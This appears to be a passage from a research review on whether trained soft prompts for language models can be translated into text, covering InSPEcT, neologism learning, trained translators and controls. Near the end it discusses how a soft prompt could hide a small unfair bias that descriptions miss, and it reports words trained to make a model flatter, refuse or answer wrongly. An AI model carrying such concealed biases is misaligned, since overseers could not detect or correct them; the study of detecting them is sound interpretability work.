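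The limit also applies only when the prompt comes before the text, because in a left-to-right model, vectors placed after the text would pick up information from it. Nor does the limit cover the "bark" experiment, which changed only the words' own vectors, because changing a word's vector directly changes its query and key. Petrov and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a fixed attention head can approximate any sparse attention pattern if someone controls all of its input vectors.

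Experiments on small transformers tested the limit with prefix-tuning, which inserts trained vectors at every layer and is at least as powerful as a soft prompt. A one-layer model had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. After all its weights were retrained, it sorted them in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with only a trained prefix it never produced the correct descending order.

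Another model was trained on four tasks in equal proportions: sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two. When nothing in the input indicated which task to do, it was right about a quarter of the time. A prefix of one vector per layer raised its accuracy to between 90% and 98%.

In a deeper model, a longer prefix also produced a new combination, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But it reached only 1% on a counting task that replaces each number with how often it occurs. In a comparable test, a small change to the weights, with as many trained parameters as the prefix, reached 92% on the counting task.

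Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts select and combine skills that a model already has. They acknowledge that toy models can't show how far this applies to large models, which have many more skills to combine. If it does apply, there may often be short descriptions of what a prefix does. For example, the prefix for ascending order can be described as "sort upwards", although the small model works only with digits and couldn't follow those words.

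### Prompts as evidence

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar conclusion through probability. They treat training text as coming from many tasks, each of which produces its own kind of sequence. The best a model can do without knowing the task τ is to average over all of them:

P(next | text) = Σ_τ P(next | text, τ) P(τ | text)

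The last factor is how probable each task is, given the text so far. A prompt adds evidence about the task at the start of the text. It works perfectly if it leaves all the probability on the task the user wants, which is possible only if training gave that task some probability.

They tested this with coin flips, for which they could calculate the ideal prediction. They trained a small transformer and an LSTM on sequences from coins with every possible bias, all equally likely. After k heads in n flips, the ideal predictor gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next flip lands heads. They then looked for a prompt that would make the networks predict the flips of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time.

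A written prompt here is a list of flips. Six flips with no heads would start the ideal predictor at 0.125, and six with one head would start it at 0.25. Both predictions would keep drifting as new flips arrived, because six flips are weak evidence. A list of 98 flips with 19 heads gives a prediction of exactly 0.2, which drifts much less.

Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 sequences of six coin flips as prompts, and none reached the best possible score. A soft prompt of six trained vectors, each with 128 numbers, reached it in both networks. Trained vectors with only two numbers each, the size of the raw input, did not, so the extra width may explain the difference. The meaning of the successful soft prompt still fits into a short sentence: the coin lands heads one time in five.

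The next target was a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with each equally likely. A good predictor for this task starts with equal probability on the two biases and shifts most of it to one after a few flips. But a network that began with all biases equally likely can't reach that starting state from any list of flips. The state has one peak at 0.2 and another at 0.8, while the network's probabilities for the coin's bias always form a single peak.

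The proof covers only lists of flips. Trained vectors improved the predictions but also fell short of the optimum, whether there were six or 25, while retraining the weights succeeded. The task is easy to describe in words, but no prompt tested fully conveyed it to this network. The obstacle comes from the network's training, since a model that had seen only two kinds of coin could continue to treat both as possible.

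More surprisingly, an untrained transformer with a soft prompt came close to the ideal predictor for random coins and did fairly well on the two-coin task, although its predictions soon got worse beyond the 50 flips used to train the prompt. An untrained network has no learned probabilities for tasks, so the prompt can't have worked by updating them. It must have acted more directly on the network's computations, as in Hsu and Lai's construction. Genewein and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't strictly cover soft prompts.

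### Whether a given soft prompt has a short translation

The counting argument shows that some vectors have no short written equivalent. It doesn't show that any particular soft prompt is one of them, because training for a task doesn't force a prompt to use its whole capacity. The BoolQ prompts that may only have switched a model's usual answer from "no" to "yes" would have needed just one of the tens of thousands of bits available.

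One text that reproduces a soft prompt's effect on new questions is enough to show that a translation exists, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none does. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* also tested written prompts derived from its soft prompts. The trained vectors did better on every image collection where the difference was meaningful, by up to 9.9 points, but other wordings might have come closer. Genewein and colleagues could rule out every prompt of six flips by trying all 64. A vocabulary of 131,072 tokens allows 2¹⁰² prompts of six tokens, far too many to try.

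## Asking a model to put a learned vector into words

Unlike nearest-token projection, several newer methods run the vectors through a model and have it write an explanation. The explanation can be as long as necessary and can reflect what several vectors do together. Researchers call this self-verbalisation when the same model is steered by the vectors and explains them.

However, a language model writes fluent text whatever input it receives, so its explanation of a vector may be a guess. As with the nearest words, the most direct test of whether the explanation is faithful is to replace the vector with it and check whether the model behaves the same way.

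### Definitions for points that belong to no token

An early experiment on GPT-J, an open language model with 4,096-dimensional token vectors, showed the problem. In *Mapping the semantic void*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Watkins (mwatkins, 2023) inserted points that belong to no token into a simple prompt asking for a definition. The model's definitions depended on the point's distance from the average of all the token vectors. A few odd subjects recurred at various distances, such as holes, small flat yellowish-white things, and people who aren't members of the British royal family.

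Watkins continued the search in later posts. *Mapping the semantic void II* tracked how the definitions changed along lines from a token towards the average, away from it, and between two tokens. *Mapping the semantic void III* moved points in random directions by various distances and recorded how the definitions decayed. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* extended the experiments to fifteen other open models from four families and found many of the same strange definitions.

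This agreement suggests that the definitions came largely from patterns the models learned in training. Separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, so a random point in one model has no counterpart in another. But models trained on similar text learn similar ways of wording a definition. A reader's comment under *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* gives a similar explanation. The model starts with a common form, "a thing that is not …", and fills in an ordinary noun. It then has to add a condition to complete the sentence, but the vector contains no information that could supply one.

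The definitions changed with the vectors' distance from the average, so the vectors had some influence. A text can therefore depend on a vector without describing it.

### Inserting a soft prompt into a list of descriptions

A description of a trained soft prompt can be checked against the prompt's effect, whereas a random point has no correct definition. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) applied their method, InSPEcT, to the five classification tasks that Khashabi and colleagues had used.

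InSPEcT runs the model on the soft prompt and saves the vector at each prompt position after a chosen layer. It then runs the model on a second text, which lists descriptions of a few other tasks, such as "Identify the type of this email: spam or not spam", and ends in a row of x's, one for each saved vector. At another chosen layer, InSPEcT replaces the vectors at the x's with the saved ones, and the model continues the text. If the saved vectors work like a task description, the continuation should describe the soft prompt's task in the same format as the examples.

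Ramati and colleagues trained prompts of 7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. One correct description of a film-review prompt was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Others were closer to lists, such as "Sports? Technology? Business? World?" for the news task.

Each description received two scores. The class rate is the share of the task's possible answers that appear in the description. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the description shares with the most similar of 8 to 10 reference descriptions, not counting common words such as "the". The best descriptions had a class rate of 1.0 and a ROUGE-1 score of 0.8 to 0.9. The results leave out TREC, the question-sorting task, because its prompts had poor accuracy and poor descriptions.

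A high class rate does not establish that the model is describing the task, because the model may be carrying out all or part of the task instead. Training a film-review prompt makes the model more likely to write "positive" or "negative", and the prompt may have the same effect when InSPEcT inserts it into a list of descriptions.

Choosing the layers is another difficulty. Kongsomjit and colleagues report that most pairs of layers produce nonsense and that the InSPEcT paper and its code don't specify the best pair. They therefore tried all 1,024 pairs in a 32-layer Llama model and kept the one whose output best matched the true description. This search requires the true description, so it wouldn't help someone who doesn't already know what a soft prompt does. Trying so many pairs can also produce a match by chance. If each pair independently had a 1 in 200 chance of producing the right labels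 by accident, at least one of the 1,024 would almost certainly do so.

When Kongsomjit and colleagues had to use one pair of layers for many new classification tasks, InSPEcT recovered none of the labels. For a prompt that sorts sentences by musical instrument, the model wrote "Identify the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe". This description is in the InSPEcT paper's list of samples, so the model probably copied it from there.

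### Accuracy and hidden biases

Ramati and colleagues found that longer prompts and prompts with higher task accuracy generally had better descriptions. They suggest that each vector in a longer prompt has to hold less information. Kongsomjit and colleagues dispute the link with accuracy. One of their soft prompts was only 41% accurate at distinguishing pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow, yet their method named all five labels.

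Both findings may be correct. An accuracy of 41% is about twice what guessing among five labels would give, and these labels are hard to tell apart. The prompt could contain the right labels even though the model often confuses them. Ramati and colleagues also included prompts saved early in training, which may contain little about their task.

InSPEcT's descriptions of SST-5, a task with five grades of film review, often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral". Ramati and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompts may not capture the full range of grades. But with these prompts, the model regularly gave the two answers that such descriptions left out. It answered "great" for 55.4% of the reviews graded "great" and "terrible" for 43.1% of those graded "terrible".

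Ramati and colleagues also tested whether a model could report something less obvious than the name of the task. They used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Some words in SNLI happen to occur more often with one answer, so a model can learn to rely on them. They trained ten soft prompts on SNLI and asked which features the model used for each label. As training progressed, these words appeared in the answers more often than they did with the untrained prompts. Common words and randomly chosen words, included for comparison, appeared slightly less often.

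They then checked the model's predictions for bias. If 65% of the pairs containing "outside" were true implications but the model predicted that 70% were, they counted a bias of 5 percentage points. The bias was positive on average when the description contained such a word and around zero when it didn't. This is better evidence than a high class rate, because the description helped to predict mistakes that couldn't be predicted from the task's name.

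The p-value, about 3 in 100 billion, probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because many of the comparisons come from the same ten prompts and so aren't independent. Training could also have increased both the biased words and the biased predictions without one reflecting the other. Comparing prompts trained for the same length of time would help rule this out.

InSPEcT's descriptions aren't meant to replace the soft prompts. Ramati and colleagues say that a description, unlike the soft prompt, doesn't necessarily make the model answer with the task's labels.

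### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, used replacement as their main test. They added a neologism, or newly invented word, to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trained only that word's vector. Each training example paired a question followed by "Give me a ⟨word⟩ answer", with the new word in place of ⟨word⟩, with an answer that had some property, such as being one sentence long. They trained the vector to make the model favour these answers over its usual ones and give them a high probability.

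They trained seven such words, each on 2,100 examples, starting from the vector for "accurate" or "single". They then asked Gemma what the word meant, although the training examples never included a definition. Finally, they replaced the word with Gemma's definition and tested the model on 100 new questions, a procedure they call plug-in evaluation. For a measured property x, such as the number of sentences, the share of the gap closed is

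(x − usual value) / (value in the training answers − usual value)

| Property of the answers | Trained word | Gemma's long definition | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Shorter | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
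| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long definitions worked nearly as well as the trained words for most of the properties. Guessing can't easily explain this, because definitions that ignored the vectors would have to produce flattery for one word and refusals for another. The main failure was on frequent use of the word "like". The trained word raised the share of "like" in answers from 0.3% to about 9%, while the definition raised it only to about 3%. Frequent use of one word is easy to describe, so the model failed to find an adequate description even though one existed.

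The result for wrong answers shows a weakness in the test. A judge model rated wrongness from 1 to 10, and the definition raised the score to about 9.3, compared with 7.6 for the training answers. One of Gemma's explanations of this word was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", with sentences cut short or random characters. An answer of random characters would probably score as very wrong, but it wouldn't resemble an ordinary incorrect answer. A description can therefore match the vector on the measured property but change the answers differently. Comparing the model's next-token probabilities would be a stricter test.

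Some synonyms worked even though they made little sense to people. Gemma's suggested synonyms for the word that produces one-sentence answers included "lack". The request "Give me a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65% of the gap. It also reduced the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

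The baseline for these figures has no added request, so part of the effect could come from asking for any strange kind of answer. Trying other unsuitable nouns in place of "lack" would help test this. Even so, the example shows that a description may reproduce an effect without explaining it to a reader.

### Training vectors inside a sentence

The new words were trained inside sentences from the start, whereas ordinary soft prompts usually come before the text. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, a personal research page from April 2026, argues that this difference determines whether a model can describe the vectors. At each training step, its method chooses a frame for the soft prompt, such as "Be ___", "Act ___", "Please ___" or "You should ___".

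The experiments used four vectors and Gemma 3 4B. The target was the same model's behaviour after a known written instruction, which served as the correct description. For "Be concise", an ordinary soft prompt closed 97% of the KL gap to the target, and a framed one closed 99%. The model described the two prompts very differently, even though their measured effects were almost the same.

Gemma's answers to the ordinary prompt included "Rewrite." and "You asked me to summarize your initial instruction in a concise way." Its answers to the framed prompt included "Be concise.", "Concise." and "Please be brief and concise." The first of these is exactly the original instruction, so using it in place of the vectors would close the whole gap.

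A second soft prompt made the model respond in Spanish. When asked about the ordinary version, the model answered in Spanish. None of the printed answers said that the instruction was to use Spanish, though one offered to put it "in plain Spanish". When asked about the framed version, the model answered in English, "Please respond in Spanish." The ordinary prompt affected how the model wrote the description as well as how it answered questions. A similar effect may explain some of the label lists that InSPEcT produced.

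The page used sparse autoencoders to look for a cause. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed list. Researchers call these directions features and label each one by looking at the text that activates it most. For example, one feature might respond to words about brevity. If the autoencoder rebuilds a vector badly, that vector is probably unlike those that ordinary text produces.

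At layer 17, in the middle of the model, the reconstruction error for the ordinary "concise" prompt was roughly 50 times the level for random tokens. For the framed prompt it fell back towards that level. The framed prompts also shared more features with their targets. (The third target is a change in the model's internal vectors that makes it write in a literary style.)

| Target | Features active for the target | Shared by the ordinary prompt | Shared by the framed prompt |
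|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 532 | 5 | 36 |
| Respond in Spanish | 210 | 10 | 27 |
| Literary style | 3,579 | 21 | 73 |

The framed "concise" prompt shared features for conciseness and brevity with the written instruction, which fits its better description. But they shared only 36 of 532 features, or about 7%, and the figure for Spanish is 13%. The page's claim that framing recovers the written instruction's internal features is therefore too strong. Two inputs can have nearly the same effect on a model's output while activating mostly different features.

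The increase in shared features for literary style, from 21 to 73, is also less informative than it looks, because it came largely from the framed prompt activating more features. The ordinary prompt activated 21 features, and the target shared all of them. The framed prompt activated 92, and the target shared 73 of them, or 79%.

The researcher created the third target by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, not by writing an instruction. The vector pushed the model away from its usual role as a helpful assistant and towards that of a dramatic narrator. The framed prompt closed 66% of the gap, compared with 76% for the ordinary prompt, so a prompt that is easier to describe may sometimes perform worse.

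Gemma's descriptions of the framed version included "Emulate J.G. Ballard." and "Be a dark, brooding, and intensely self-aware narrator." An accompanying summary, *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), also lists the style of William S. Burroughs. Other descriptions named things that don't seem to exist, such as "the voice of Iaeb Jagthos" and a "Bijagalese windjammer". The summary treats the descriptions as different views of the same behaviour. But a reader can't check an invented name against anything, and neither page reports how much of the gap any of these descriptions would close if it replaced the soft prompt.

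The detailed results cover only three targets on one small model, which is too little to establish a general rule. The summary reports that the method also worked for wrong answers. InSPEcT obtained some correct descriptions from ordinary soft prompts, so training inside a sentence isn't strictly necessary. However, InSPEcT's list of sample descriptions may provide context when the model reads the vectors.

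*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* provides separate evidence that context matters, using soft prompts for arithmetic. When asked about the vectors alone, the model wrote incoherent fragments in Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. When the question also included a list of numbers in the training format, the model usually named the right operation. With the numbers 53 and 93, it described one prompt's task as finding their sum and another's as multiplying them. The numbers were the same, so the difference must have come from the vectors.

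Even with this context, the descriptions didn't always match the prompts' performance. The prompt for adding one-digit numbers gave the correct answer in 96% of tests, but the model most often described the task as continuing a sequence.

### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that the soft prompts steer, to explain those prompts, instead of relying on the unchanged model to do so. They adjusted a small set of added weights. Each training example paired a soft prompt of 20 vectors with a written description of its task. To get enough pairs, they first had to train a separate soft prompt for each task.

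One translator was trained on thousands of invented classification tasks and wrote lists of labels. On new tasks of this kind, it named 80% of the correct labels. A second translator was trained on 539 varied language tasks and wrote full instructions. In a test on 96 other tasks, the original model received the translated instruction in place of the soft prompt. Its answers were scored by ROUGE-L, which compares two texts by the longest series of words they share in the same order.

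The soft prompts scored about 0.70 on average and the translations 0.22, or about 32% of the soft prompts' score. InSPEcT's descriptions scored 0.09, or 13%. A generic request to predict the output, with no information about the task, also scored lower than the translations. Because a model can score something without any description, the translations kept a somewhat smaller share of the soft prompts' benefit than of their score. If the generic request scored between 0 and 0.09, the translations kept between 21% and 31% of the improvement over it.

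The 32% shouldn't be read as the accuracy of the translations, because even a perfect translation might retain only about a third of the soft prompt's score. In a check on the training tasks, the original written instructions scored only 0.236, about a third of what the soft prompts achieved. On the test tasks, the translations scored close to the original instructions, and 25% of them scored at least as high. Soft prompts may do better because they also lead the model to give answers of the expected length and format, which ROUGE-L rewards.

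Some of the 0.22 also comes from information outside the vectors. For each soft prompt, Kongsomjit and colleagues generated ten translations, tried them on the task's training examples and kept the best. Without this selection, the score was 0.18. The generic request was not selected this way, so a fairer comparison would use the best of ten instructions written without seeing the soft prompt, chosen by the same method.

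The translator wrote fluent instructions even when they were wrong. It described the SST-5 prompt, which grades film reviews, as sorting sentences into invitations, calls to repost a message and other information. For Subj, it correctly named the labels "subjective" and "objective" but added that the sentences were reviews of food products on Amazon. A translator trained on many instructions learns what they usually look like, so it can fill in missing details convincingly.

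The translator also learned from descriptions of what each prompt was for, not what it did to the model. None of these descriptions mentioned a hidden bias, so the translator wasn't trained to report one. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that it can name a task but can't explain how the prompt solves it, and suggest training future translators on descriptions of the smaller steps involved.

### The same method without the vectors

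The object-finding study, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, includes a control that the translator test lacks. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B directly about its soft prompts didn't work well. The model usually referred to the space character that the vectors had started from. When the question included an image, the vectors made the model list objects instead of explaining anything.

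The study therefore used an indirect method. With the soft prompt in place, the model described the objects in each training image, and a second step combined these descriptions into one written instruction. The model then received the instruction without the soft prompt. For comparison, the study repeated the procedure without the soft prompt at any stage.

| What the model received | Average score on 20 image collections |
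|---|---|
| Names of the objects only | 10.8 |
| Names and handwritten instructions | 11.3 |
| Instruction made without the soft prompt | 12.2 |
| Instruction made with the soft prompt | 12.5 |
| Soft prompt in a fixed position | 14.2 |
| Soft prompt in the better of two positions | 14.7 |

The written instruction reached 12.5 of the soft prompt's 14.7 points, or 85%, which looks like a good translation. But the same procedure reached 12.2 without the soft prompt. Of the 3.9 points that the soft prompt added to the object names alone, the written instruction recovered 1.7, and only 0.3 of those depended on the vectors. (The 14.7 is also slightly generous, because the study chose the better position using the test images.)

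The average gain of 0.3 points is uncertain, because the main results come from single runs and retraining a soft prompt with a different random seed often changes its score by more than that. Using the soft prompt to write the instruction raised the score on ten collections by an average of 1.9 points and lowered it on the other ten by an average of 1.4. The gains were largest for aerial images (4.1 points) and documents (2.6), where the model's own descriptions may have left out more. These two gains could be real, but confirming them would take repeated runs.

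The study also compared the vectors with their descriptions on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. The vectors did better on 18 of the 20 collections, averaging 11.6 against 9.3, even though they had been trained for a different model. Elsewhere, the study gives the vectors' average as 10.7. The new model scored 9.9 with neither, so the descriptions don't seem to have helped on average.

### Telling a description from a guess

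One way to prevent invented explanations is to calculate a description of the vector instead of having a model write one. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, studied soft prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They took the vector that CLIP's text network produces from each prompt and expressed it as a weighted sum of the vectors for 10,000 common words.

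This method can't produce a fluent but false sentence, though its results are hard to read. A close match (cosine similarity 0.98) took about 450 words. For satellite images of farmland, training moved "farmland" and "crops" out of the ten most heavily weighted words and moved "defend" and "baseman" in. Kamiya and colleagues warn that words with similar vectors can replace one another in the sum, so some of these changes may come from the method rather than from training. They didn't test whether the listed words have the same effect as the prompt.

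For methods that write sentences, the simplest control is to ask the same question with an untrained vector or with none. If the answer is equally good, the trained vector wasn't needed. The object-finding study used this control for whole instructions, and Ramati and colleagues used it for the biased words in SNLI.

Another control is to take one description of each soft prompt for n different tasks, remove the labels, shuffle the descriptions, and ask someone to match them to the prompts. Random matching will get one right on average, whatever n is, and the chance of getting them all right is 1 in n!, or 1 in 120 for five tasks. Much better matching would show that the descriptions contain information from the vectors. The test is easier to pass when the tasks are very different, so it should include some similar ones, such as grading film reviews in two categories and in five.

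Matching doesn't require complete descriptions. Replacing the vector with a description tests how much of the vector's effect the description captures. A description that fails this test isn't necessarily a guess, because even an accurate one may not reproduce the effect, as with Zhang and colleagues' instruction to check intermediate results.

A description can also pass the test and still be incomplete, especially if the measure is an average. Suppose the soft prompt in Khashabi and colleagues' example, which ranks job applicants, treats 2% of them unfairly. An accurate description of the main task could give the same result for the other 98%, and the average score would hardly show the difference. Looking at the individual applicants for whom the soft prompt and the description disagree would be more informative. Asking the model which features it relies on, as Ramati and colleagues did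 with SNLI, can suggest which groups of applicants to compare first.
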